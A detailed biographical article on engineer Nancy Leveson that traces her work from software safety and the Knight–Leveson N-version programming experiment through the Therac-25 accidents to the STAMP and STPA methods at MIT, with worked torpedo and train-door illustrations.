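# The career of Nancy Leveson, from UCLA computer science to MIT system safety

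## From UCLA to a first faculty post, and the difference between safety and reliability

Nancy Leveson is an American computer scientist and engineer, and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She studies how accidents happen in complex systems such as aircraft, weapons and medical machines, and how engineers can prevent them. Her reputation rests first on software safety, the study of how software can contribute to hazards in the system it controls and how to prevent this. Taylor (2018), in *A History of Software Engineering in ICS at UC Irvine*, credits her with establishing it as a subfield. At MIT she later developed a general method for engineering safe systems, in which software is only one part.

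| From | Institution | Degrees or post |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1981 | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | B.A., M.S. and Ph.D. (Ph.D. in 1980) |
| 1981 | University of California, Irvine | Computer science faculty |
| 1993 | University of Washington, Seattle | Boeing Professor of Computer Science and Engineering |
| 1999 | MIT | Professor of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and of Engineering Systems |

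Richard Taylor, a colleague at Irvine, says Leveson was on the faculty there until 1994. On her MIT home page, which the online database LittleSis reproduces in *Nancy Leveson*, she dates her move to Seattle to 1993 ("in search of rain"). The earlier date looks right, since Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), a July article about a radiation therapy machine, already gives her address as the University of Washington. The date of her move to MIT comes from her department's profile, MIT AeroAstro's *Nancy Leveson*.

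### Before safety

Leveson took all her degrees at UCLA, in mathematics, management and computer science. It was a good place to learn computing, as the ARPANET, the network that grew into the Internet, had started there in 1969. Daniel Berry, who joined the computer science faculty in 1972, recalls in the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Daniel Berry celebrates half a century as a professor of computer science* (2022) that students wanted programming assignments because they could not use a computer without one.

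Her first publications were about information systems, not accidents. The bibliography *Nancy G. Leveson* begins in 1981 with a paper on "semantic integrity" (roughly, the rules data must obey to make sense) in a distributed information system, which is spread over several machines. Leveson, Wasserman and Berry's *BASIS* (1983) set out a behavioral approach to specifying information systems. A specification is a statement of what a program must do; programmers write the program to fit it, and testers check the program against it. She was still publishing on database modeling in 1985. So she came to safety with a background in specifying what a program should do, and the problem she met at Irvine was that a program could meet its specification and still kill people.

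### The call from Hughes Aircraft

About a week after Leveson started her first faculty job, she got a call from a system safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft, a defense contractor. She told the story to MIT News some thirty years later, around the publication of her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Hughes was designing a new torpedo with 15 microprocessors, and the people there "had no idea what to do about the software". Leveson replied that she knew nothing about safety or torpedoes, and that it sounded like a reliability problem. The engineer said the problem was safety, not reliability, and that Hughes could find nobody else willing to help. She said she couldn't promise much but would do what she could.

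This is one person's recollection three decades later, but its timing fits Thomas and Leveson's *Applying existing safety design techniques to software safety* (1981), an Irvine technical report from the year of her appointment. The title also suggests that the first plan was to try safety engineers' existing techniques on programs. The call fits the place too, since California had a strong aerospace industry, and Taylor describes a 1980s grant program in which the University of California matched what companies put into joint research.

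Her guess that Hughes had a reliability problem was natural. Reliability is the probability that a component or system does what its specification says for a given time under given conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 15 microprocessors has a 99.9% chance of working through a whole run, that they fail independently, and that the torpedo needs all of them. The chance that all 15 work is then 0.999^15, or about 98.5%, so roughly one run in 67 fails. Engineers have well-known ways to reduce that failure rate, such as buying better parts or installing spares that take over when a part fails.

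The caller had something else in mind, which takes two more terms to explain. An accident is an unplanned event that ends in a loss, such as injury or damage. Somebody has to decide which losses count. A torpedo is built to sink ships, so sinking an enemy ship is not an accident, but sinking the submarine that fired it is. A hazard is a state of a system that, together with some conditions in its surroundings, can lead to a loss. An armed torpedo heading for its own submarine is in a hazardous state, even though it may miss or the submarine may get out of the way. Engineers concentrate on the hazard because they can design what the torpedo does but have little control over its surroundings.

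System safety is the engineering discipline that finds hazards and eliminates or controls them through design and management. Aerospace engineers created it in the 1950s for the intercontinental ballistic missiles the United States was building, and Leveson described it to MIT News as an early application of systems thinking to engineering. The alternative, learning from accidents, is too dangerous with nuclear missiles. Leveson (2019) returns to nuclear weapons in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, where she argues that conservative techniques and avoiding unnecessarily complex software in critical functions kept nuclear command systems from catastrophe in the past.

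Designers can either eliminate a hazard or control it. A torpedo that can only run straight cannot come back, so its designers have eliminated the hazard of a return. A homing torpedo has to be able to turn, so its designers must control the hazard instead, for instance with a device that disarms the warhead once the torpedo has swung too far from its launch heading. Designers can choose between the two types only at the start of a project. Leveson complained to MIT News that design engineers often see no hazard analysis until most or all of the design is complete, when few cheap and effective repairs remain.

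### Two imaginary torpedoes

The two cases that follow are illustrations, with made-up numbers, and have no connection with the real Hughes design.

This torpedo is reliable but unsafe. Its specification requires it to steer toward the loudest ship noise in range and explode on contact, and it does so in 999 runs out of 1,000. But the specification doesn't exclude the submarine that launched it. In one run out of 100, that submarine is the loudest thing in the water, and the torpedo turns around and hits it even though every microprocessor and line of code has worked.

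*Unreliable but safe.* This torpedo's guidance computer crashes in one run out of five. But its specification forbids turning back, and a separate, simple circuit cuts the motor and disarms the warhead whenever the computer stops responding. That circuit fails, with fatal results, in one crash out of 10,000. In all other crashes, the torpedo sinks harmlessly.

A line of probability theory puts the two on the same footing. Write R for reliability, the chance that a run meets the specification. Then

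P(loss) = R × P(loss, given that the run meets the specification) + (1 − R) × P(loss, given that it does not)

For the reliable torpedo, R is 0.999 and the chance of a loss when everything works is 0.01. Even if all its failures are harmless, it sinks its own submarine about once in 100 runs. For the crash-prone torpedo, R is only 0.8, but a run that meets the specification never causes a loss. Its failures cause a loss with probability 0.0001, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.0001, or one loss in 50,000 runs. It fails 200 times as often as the reliable torpedo but is about 500 times less likely to sink its own submarine.

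The formula also shows that better microprocessors reduce only the losses from failed runs. As R approaches 1, those losses disappear, while the losses from runs in which everything worked rise slightly because there are more such runs. Safety and reliability can also conflict. A circuit that disarms the warhead will occasionally trip unnecessarily and spoil a run that would have succeeded, so an engineer whose only target is reliability has a reasonable argument for removing it.

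The reliable torpedo's specification lacks a clause about the launching submarine, and a torpedo that reliably met the corrected specification would be safe. But somebody has to discover that the clause is missing, and they can't do that by measuring the torpedo against the old specification. They might discover it by starting from the loss, a sunken submarine, and asking what the torpedo could do to cause it. Taylor describes Leveson's research at Irvine in similar terms, saying that safety analysis was meant to show only that software "did not do anything drastically wrong", not that it did what it was supposed to do.

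Reliability still matters to safety. The crash-prone torpedo is safe because it stops in the water when it fails, which is harmless. An airliner at cruising height has no such harmless state, so losing all its engines is both a failure and a hazard. The torpedo's safety also depends on which losses count. If an enemy is shooting back, a torpedo that fails in one run out of five may get the crew killed, and whoever drew up the list of losses for peacetime handling would have to revise it.

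### Why software strains the older methods

Leveson told MIT News that engineers assume, and are taught, that safety and reliability are the same thing, and she gave a historical reason. The electromechanical systems of the past were simple enough to test exhaustively, so engineers could remove the design errors before anyone used the system. After that, the remaining dangers were broken parts and operator mistakes, so making the parts reliable went most of the way toward making the system safe. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* gives a similar account of accident models, the general pictures of causation that investigators work from. Engineers devised the traditional models to explain failures of physical devices in relatively simple systems.

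Software removes the condition that made this work, because nobody can test it exhaustively. A program that only reads two 32-bit numbers and produces an answer has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A real control program reads many sensors repeatedly and stores some of the readings, so the order and timing of the inputs matter too. With 15 processors passing messages to one another, there are far too many cases to test. Testers therefore try a sample, and design errors remain when the software goes into service. A sample that resembles normal use can give a decent estimate of reliability, but it is much weaker evidence about rare combinations of events. A trial in which the launching submarine is the loudest ship in range, for example, will happen only if somebody thinks of staging it.

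The other difficulty is that software can cause harm while meeting its specification. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, which looks back on the radiation overdoses after thirty years, reports a still widespread belief that software does not fail as the hardware it replaces does. Designers who hold this belief often replace hardware backups and interlocks (devices that physically block a dangerous action) with more software. The belief is partly true, since programs do not wear out or break physically, and this is probably why it lasts. But that means a fault in a program is a design fault, present since the code was written, and the older methods assumed that design faults had been removed before a system entered service.

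Leveson told MIT News that accidents increasingly come from unsafe interactions among components that have not failed, meaning that each satisfies its requirements. For example, a chemical reactor may need cooling water flowing before the catalyst is added. If nobody has told the programmer about this order, the computer may open the catalyst valve first. The reactor then overheats, although an engineer who checked the two valves and the computer separately would find that each works as specified.

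According to Leveson, two standard protections, redundancy and safety margins, are also much less effective for software. A second pump helps because two pumps seldom wear out at the same moment, but two copies of one program will make the same mistake on the same input. A builder unsure of a load can make the beam twice as thick, but a programmer has no comparable way to add a safety margin to a line of code.

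Leveson's strongest statement to MIT News was that in complex systems very reliable components "will have only minor impact on accidents". She gave no figures, and parts do still break, so the size of the impact must vary a good deal from one industry to another. The Hughes engineer's point holds without figures, because a count of failures leaves out every accident in which nothing failed. In 1981 neither he nor Leveson had a method for finding potential accidents of that kind in a program.

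## How software safety became a research field

By 1986 Leveson had turned the question from Hughes into a research program. That year she published a survey of the subject, *Software Safety: Why, What, and How*, and a technical report on her group's work at Irvine, *Building safe software*. The report begins with the problem that designers of safety-critical systems were asking for reliability on the order of one failure in a thousand years, and nobody knew how to write software that reliable, or even how to measure it. But most failures are only a nuisance. If just a few kinds can kill somebody, engineers can start from those and try to rule them out, even though other bugs remain.

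### Working backward through a program

Safety engineers already had fault tree analysis, which begins with an unwanted event and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, engineers developed it in the 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Leveson's example is a hospital monitoring system in which a patient gets the wrong treatment. One branch of the tree leads to a nurse who does not respond to an alarm, and another to a computer that fails to raise one. Software fault tree analysis continues from the computer, where an ordinary fault tree stops, into the code.

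Here is the small program fragment she used to show how:

```
A := F(Y);
B := X - 5.0;
if A > B then Sub1;
```

Suppose that Sub1 opens a valve, and that opening it now would be dangerous. The analyst assumes that the program has called Sub1 and asks how that could have happened. The program calls Sub1 only if A is greater than B. The first line sets A to F(Y) and the second sets B to X − 5, so the analyst now has to work out whether any inputs could make F(Y) greater than X − 5.

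The analysis can end in two ways, which we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose F(Y) is 2Y, where Y is a pressure between 0 and 10, and X is a temperature that never falls below 30. Then F(Y) is at most 20 and X − 5 is at least 25, so F(Y) cannot exceed X − 5. This contradicts the assumption, so this code cannot open the valve. But if the temperature can fall to 20, a pressure of 10 makes F(Y) 20 while X − 5 is only 15, and the valve opens. The engineer then has to add a check on the inputs or hardware that blocks the valve.

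Leveson drew up a template for each common type of statement. For an if-then-else, either the condition was true and the "then" part caused the event, or it was false and the "else" part did. Her longer example is a loop that repeatedly refines an estimate, and the dangerous event is failing to produce an answer in time. One branch ends in a contradiction, because a counter would have to be at its limit just after being set to zero. The other traces the event to program inputs for which successive estimates never get close enough together, and the program can check for those inputs while it runs.

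Computer scientists already used this kind of backward reasoning to prove programs correct. Leveson's version was expected to take less work because the analyst can ignore every wrong result that does no harm and drop a path at the first contradiction. To divide the results neatly, she assumed that correct ones are safe. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a finding by safety engineers, cited in the same report, that poor foresight and errors in specifications cause most software safety problems. An analyst who starts a tree from a real hazard can still find a dangerous path that the specification permits, but only if somebody has listed the hazard.

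She acknowledged that there was not enough evidence that the technique was practical, because the published examples were two systems of about 1,000 lines each. The technique spread anyway. *Safety verification of Ada programs using software fault trees* (Leveson, Cha and Shimeall, 1991) extended the templates to Ada, a language common in safety-critical projects, including its features for running tasks at the same time. Ordonio (1993), a student at the Naval Postgraduate School, built a tool to automate part of the work on Ada programs. NASA's handbook still describes the method, based mostly on the work of Leveson and her colleagues.

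### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Redundancy offered another route, as long as the spare program was not a copy: two teams working apart might make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. Say there are three versions and each fails with probability p. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is

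P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three versions each failed once in 1,000 runs, and failed independently, the majority would be wrong only about 3 times per million runs, so three mediocre programs would make an excellent system. Some advocates concluded that the individual versions would need less testing, and one suggestion was to buy them by mail order from hobbyists.

That calculation depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Suppose instead that one in ten of each version's failures comes from a difficult input on which all three fail. Such inputs turn up in 100 runs per million, and voting doesn't help with them. The system then fails in about 102 runs per million, 34 times the estimate. Better programmers would make the system more reliable, but they wouldn't close the gap. If each version failed only once in 10,000 runs, with the same share of common failures, the system would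 fail more than 300 times as often as independence predicts.

Leveson and John Knight, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, suspected that people make the same mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Their experiment, funded in part by NASA and Hughes, produced her best-known early result. They described it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

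Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. For each input, they compared each version's 241 results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the students' versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

Some coincidences are bound to happen by chance, so the test compares the count with what chance would give. Let n be the number of inputs, K the number with more than one failure, and q the probability of such an input if failures are independent. Then

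z = (K − nq) / √(nq(1 − q))

measures how many standard deviations separate the count from the prediction. The versions' individual failure rates give an expected count, nq, of about 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was ten times as high, and z was 100.51. Anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. The larger pile-ups are even harder to put down to chance. On the same failure rates, independence predicts less than one input in the million on which three or more versions fail, and there were 704.

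The shared mistakes were easy ones to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. A common teacher could not explain the pattern, because the shared faults appeared at both universities.

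Voting still reduced failures by a factor of about 18, from 0.0007 of inputs for the average version to 0.00004 for the average group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been roughly 0.000001. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied, and advised waiting for more evidence before using the technique in crucial systems whose reliability analysis assumed independence.

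### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. Knight and Leveson finally answered at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections one by one and is heated in tone.

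Most of the criticism concerned method. Avizienis held that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and not N-version programming as UCLA had developed it. The students had worked alone, for one term, from a six-page specification, without a formal protocol for communication. UCLA's own study with Honeywell used paid two-person teams and a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition, and that their programs failed less often than those in every UCLA study that gave failure rates. They also argued that the longer specification limited the diversity that was supposed to protect the system, because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results.

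The UCLA group also reported different results. Of 82 faults that its teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the vote is then lost just as it would be with identical faults. This reply is decisive because the dispute was about failures, not faults. Knight and Leveson also could find no test of independence in the UCLA papers.

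Joseph's objection to the definition of failure deserves more consideration than it got. He argued that a multi-version system gives a wrong result only if the failed versions give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that if giving no answer counts as success, anyone can make a program perfectly reliable by having it abort every time. They were right about reliability, but whether giving no answer is safe depends on the system. Their own 1986 paper describes Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs disagree, so a detected disagreement stops the trains and hurts nobody.

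A larger experiment sponsored by NASA, in which four universities produced 20 versions, settled the statistical question. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported that failures were again not independent, though groups of three again did much better than single versions. Knight and the critic Kelly were both co-authors. It remained unclear whether a stricter process would reduce shared failures, because nobody had compared two processes on the same problem.

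Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no test can justify the assumption that versions fail independently at the reliability airliners need. The usual target for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The question has come back now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

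### The Therac-25

While researchers argued about adding safeguards, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had removed some from the Therac-25, its computer-controlled machine for radiation therapy. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. They could learn nothing about the background of the one programmer who had written the software, and had to infer much about how AECL managed the work.

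That programmer had started from the code of an older machine, the Therac-6, and some of the same routines also ran on the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the new machine and relied on software instead. Investigators later found related software errors in the Therac-20, where the hardware had prevented them from injuring anyone. Inspecting the code alone would not have shown that it was harmless in the Therac-20 but lethal in the new machine.

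AECL had made a fault tree in 1983, but the only computer faults it included were hardware faults. The company left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of "Computer selects wrong energy" at 10⁻¹¹ and gave no justification for the number.

The company's response to the accidents is the strongest part of the case. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and told users that the machine was now safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose that December, AECL told the clinic that this was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. No one found a software error until after two more overdoses, in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. The error was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two tasks reaches shared data first. In January 1987 a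 different software error caused an overdose to a second patient in Yakima. A counter rolled over to zero, which made the program skip a safety check.

Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing bugs one at a time would not make such a machine safe, because each repair removed one cause of overdoses and left the others. After regulators had sent its plans back several times, AECL made changes that included hardware safeguards that work whatever the software does.

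### Requirements, and a book

Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson wrote that almost all software-related accidents involve flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The Therac-25 doesn't fit this claim well because its race conditions were coding errors, although a requirement for independent checks on the beam could have made them harmless. Her research had been moving toward requirements since the 1980s. Matthew Jaffe, one of her early doctoral students at Irvine, developed criteria for judging whether a control program's specification is complete. For instance, the specification should state what the program does when an input arrives too early, too late, out of range or not at all.

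The main test of this approach was TCAS II, the system on airliners that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Leveson's group wrote a formal requirements specification of it for the Federal Aviation Administration, described in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (1994). A formal specification has a precise mathematical meaning, so a computer can analyze it, but pilots and aviation engineers also had to be able to check this one. The group therefore replaced logical formulas with tables. Each row is a condition, each column gives one combination of true and false values for those conditions, and the table is true if any column matches the situation. Mats Heimdahl, another of her students, later worked with her on software that searched the specification for situations with no defined response or with two conflicting ones. The software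 could not detect a rule that was complete and consistent but still dangerous.

Leveson published *Safeware: System Safety and Computers* in 1995, while she was Boeing Professor at the University of Washington. She had announced a book in *Software Safety*, a 1987 teaching module for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. *Safeware* treats software as one part of a system that also includes operators and managers. One of its design rules is that actions leading to a safe state should be easy and actions leading to a hazardous state should be hard.

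### Did she found the field?

The people who credit Leveson most generously were close to her. Taylor, a colleague at Irvine, says she established the subfield, and a course slide from the University of Washington's *Software safety* says she "literally wrote the book". Leveson gave a more modest account in 1987, when she told instructors that software safety had been an important topic "for many years in defense and aerospace systems".

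The military record supports her account. By 1986 a general Defense Department safety standard called for software hazard analysis, an Air Force standard for missiles required a software safety analysis, and the Navy had a similar draft standard for nuclear weapons. Others besides her group were also applying fault trees to code. Leveson credits an analyst named McIntee, who used them to find hardware faults that could make a weapon's fuze arm too early, and a researcher named Taylor, who added timing. European engineers were meeting at their own workshops on safe computer control, called Safecomp.

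These efforts lacked a place in computer science. Few classes on software safety existed in 1987, and Leveson's module offered instructors a course of 10 to 30 hours. In one exercise, students turned Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics into safety requirements for a real robot. She also trained researchers. Timothy Shimeall and Janice Stolzy, who both wrote versions for the 1986 experiment, published safety research with her, and Shimeall later supervised Ordonio's thesis on fault trees. Leveson served as editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, the journal that had published the experiment, and chaired a National Research Council committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's flight software in 1993.

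It is fair to call Leveson the founder of software safety as an academic field, though military safety engineers had recognized the problem before her and written it into their standards. In 1986 she doubted that any existing procedures could satisfy those standards, and she and her students took up the work of developing procedures that could.

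## Safety as a control problem and the research group at MIT

Leveson spent 1997–98 at MIT as the Jerome C. Hunsaker Visiting Professor of Aerospace Systems. She joined the faculty in 1999 as a professor of aeronautics and astronautics, with a second appointment in engineering systems, which combines engineering with management and social science. On her MIT home page, she joked that she had "somehow morphed herself into an aerospace engineer".

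A year after the move, Leveson decided that her field was stuck. "After about 20 years, nobody was making any progress", she recalls in MIT News' *Who ya gonna call?* (2008). In the preface to *Engineering a Safer World*, she describes engineers diligently performing safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She blamed the assumptions behind the analyses. The techniques she thought outdated included fault tree analysis, which she had spent years extending to software.

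### The trouble with chains of events

Engineers usually explained an accident as a chain of events. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson objected that the start of the chain is arbitrary. Investigators can always go back one more event, and those looking for someone to blame tend to stop when they find someone.

Investigators also choose how to link the events in an accident. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 turned toward mountains near Cali, Colombia, and crashed. The pilot had meant to select a radio beacon called Rozo and had typed R, the letter printed on the chart. The flight computer used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and required all four letters for Rozo. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how they came about. They include a captain who skipped a check, an airline that had not trained its pilots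 for duplicate names, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Any one of them fully explains the sequence, and each implies a different fix.

A chain of events also leaves out slow change. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, a worker washing pipes in December 1984 left out a disk that should have sealed one, and the worst industrial accident in history followed. By then the company had shut off refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut staff. Leveson argues that if the worker had inserted the disk, something else would have set off a disaster. She took the idea of gradual drift from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, who held that organizations under cost pressure move toward the limits of safe operation.

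Her remaining objection, which goes back to the Hughes torpedo, is that accidents can happen when nothing fails. In a reactor accident in England, the programmers had instructions that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A signal for low oil in a gearbox arrived just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer left the flow low, as specified, and the reactor overheated.

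### Accidents as inadequate control

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its basic unit is a constraint on behavior, such as "water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor". An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint that safety requires. The reason can be a broken valve, but it can also be a missing requirement or a manager's decision.

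Enforcing a constraint requires a controller, which may be a computer, a person or an organization. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, feedback about the process, and a model of how the process works and its current state. A thermostat's model may hold only one or two temperatures, while an air traffic controller's covers many aircraft and where they are heading.

Many accidents begin when this process model stops matching reality. The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander treated sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, and it lost control of the descent. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a lamp led operators to believe that a relief valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, but the lamp was wired to respond to the power supply rather than the valve's position.

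Controllers form a hierarchy. In Leveson's American example, Congress passes laws, agencies turn them into regulations, companies set policies, managers direct operators, and operators supervise computers. Constraints pass down the hierarchy, and reports on how well the constraints are working should pass back up. One hierarchy covers a system's development and another covers its operation. People in the two hierarchies need to exchange information because designers make assumptions about how customers will use the product.

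Treating safety as a control problem widens an accident investigation, as the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger shows. Rubber O-rings failed to keep hot gas from escaping through a joint in a booster rocket. An analyst using STAMP, Leveson's accident model, asks why that design could not hold the gas and why NASA launched despite erosion of the O-rings on earlier flights and engineers' warnings about cold weather.

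Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung had already drawn a similar hierarchy, from government down to the hazardous process. But they described what happened at each level as a chain of events, and they treated engineering design as an input. Leveson applied the idea of control to the machinery as well, and added system development to the hierarchy. She sensibly presented STAMP as a hypothesis about what is useful. Almost any accident looks like inadequate control afterward, so to be useful the model needs to help engineers find hazards beforehand.

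### STPA on a train door

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the method for doing that. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it for people starting on a real project. Leveson's co-author, John Thomas, is a former doctoral student of hers. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) divides the method into four steps. A computer that opens and closes train doors can illustrate them.

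To define the purpose, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent: a passenger falls out, a door strikes someone, or people cannot escape in an emergency. The matching hazards are doors that open while the train is moving or not at a platform, doors that close on a person, and doors that stay shut when people need to get out.

To model the control structure, analysts draw the train's door computer, the motor it commands, the sensors that report back, and the staff who can override it. The computer's process model has to include whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether a doorway is blocked, and whether there is an emergency.

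To identify unsafe control actions, the analysts check each command for four ways it can be unsafe: not being given when it is needed, being given when it creates a hazard, being given too early, too late or in the wrong order, and being stopped too soon or applied too long. The last applies only to commands that continue over time.

| How a command is unsafe | "Open the doors" | "Close the doors" |
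|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The train has stopped and is on fire | The train is about to leave |
| Given when dangerous | The train is moving | Someone is in the doorway |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Just before the train stops | After the train has started |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The doors stop half open in an evacuation | The motor keeps pushing against a trapped arm |

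Thomas devised a procedure for going through combinations of conditions so that analysts don't overlook one. For a computer that controls train doors, the conditions might be whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency, which make eight combinations. Opening the doors is hazardous in the four where the train is moving and the two where it has stopped away from a platform. Keeping them shut is hazardous in the two where it has stopped in an emergency. Both actions are therefore hazardous when the train has stopped away from a platform in an emergency, such as a fire in a tunnel. The engineers have to decide what the computer should do then, and it is much better to find the conflict during the analysis than when the train is in service.

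The analysts then **identify loss scenarios**. They ask how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the computer might open the doors of a moving train because it measures speed from the wheels, and the wheels have locked and are sliding on wet rails, so its process model contains a speed of zero. No component has broken, but the engineers now know that they need another way to measure speed. The analysts also look for cases in which the computer gives a safe command and the doors don't follow it, for instance because the motor jams.

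The same approach applies to human operators. In a 2016 study for General Motors, Thomas and Megan France analyzed four designs for automated parking. MIT PSASS, the research network around Leveson's group, lists the study. More automation made some driver errors less important but introduced new errors by both the driver and the computer. The highly automated designs had 50% more unsafe control actions to prevent.

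CAST, or Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, applies the same model to past accidents. Investigators reconstruct the controls that were in place and ask why each person's unsafe decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

### The group, the network and the company

Leveson's group at MIT, the System Safety Research Lab, once had 15 students. Leveson (2019) says in *Course 16 Advising Philosophy Statement* that she had cut the group to between three and five so she could work with them more closely. Most of their theses involve real industry or defense projects. Theses on the methods have dealt with the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, the painkiller Vioxx and the financial crisis. According to MIT News, the Japanese space agency sent two engineers to the lab for a couple of years to learn how she worked.

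Thomas became her main collaborator. In his 2013 dissertation, he noted that people had so far applied STPA "ad-hoc with no rigorous procedures". He supplied a formal mathematical structure for it and ways to automate parts of the analysis. He has since taken part in most of the group's trials with regulators.

The Partnership for Systems Approaches to Safety and Security (PSASS) connects the group with other parts of MIT, other universities, companies and government agencies. It lists partners in fields from railroads to oil and gas, and puts solving their problems ahead of publishing papers. Its annual workshop began in April 2012, alongside the publication of *Engineering a Safer World*. MIT News reported that more than 250 people attended the first one. One speaker had reanalyzed a Chinese train accident that killed 40 people. Engineers had blamed lightning, but he also blamed poor communication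 between operators and pressure to keep to the timetable. Another speaker hoped to use STAMP to prevent falls in restaurant kitchens.

Leveson also co-founded a consulting business, Safeware Engineering Corporation, with Grady Lee, its president. Her biography in NASA Office of Logic Design's *2006 MAPLD International Conference* (2006) mentions the company. She dedicated *Engineering a Safer World* to the engineers who taught her system safety, and particularly to Lee, "who believed in me".

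### Accident inquiries and nuclear command

Leveson advised the investigators of the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle Columbia. She served on the panel, led by James Baker, that examined BP's American refineries after the 2005 explosion at Texas City, and she advised the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

Columbia became the main example in an argument with two schools of sociology. Charles Perrow had argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact unpredictably and are so closely linked that problems spread quickly. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that Perrow considered only redundancy as a remedy, and redundancy adds complexity. Engineers can also use a less dangerous material or a simpler design.

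The other school studied "high reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers, that seemed to run dangerous technology with few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that the researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather. NASA could not wait until it understood everything. The shuttle had just over 4,000 critical components, and at any time it flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems. Before the Columbia accident, shuttle employees received screensavers counting down to the launch of Node 2, a module that would effectively complete the International Space Station. People who reliably do what such a schedule requires can still cause an accident, so Leveson's distinction between safety and reliability applies to organizations as well.

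Her 2019 essay on inadvertent nuclear war applies the argument to the command systems for nuclear weapons. Leveson recommends avoiding unnecessary complexity and using "less not more technology". She also calls for better engineering methods but cautions, 15 years after publishing STAMP, that these "are only now coming into existence" and need refinement.

### Tests of the methods

The first big application of STPA was to the US Ballistic Missile Defense System. Steve Pereira, Grady Lee and Jeffrey Howard used it to look for ways the system could launch an interceptor by accident. They found several that nobody had known about, and reported on the work in 2006. Managers used the results to plan repairs before deployment.

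Leveson illustrates the kind of flaw involved with a stand-in system. Its software lets a launch station accept firing orders if operators have released the weapons and the radar has at least one "active track", a possible incoming missile. Three criteria can make a track inactive, and operators may switch off any of them. The designers had not considered that an operator might switch off all three. Every old track would then stay active, and releasing the weapons by mistake would enable firing with no threat present. A search for broken parts seems unlikely to find this flaw. But Lee was Leveson's business partner, and a fresh team might have found new problems with any method.

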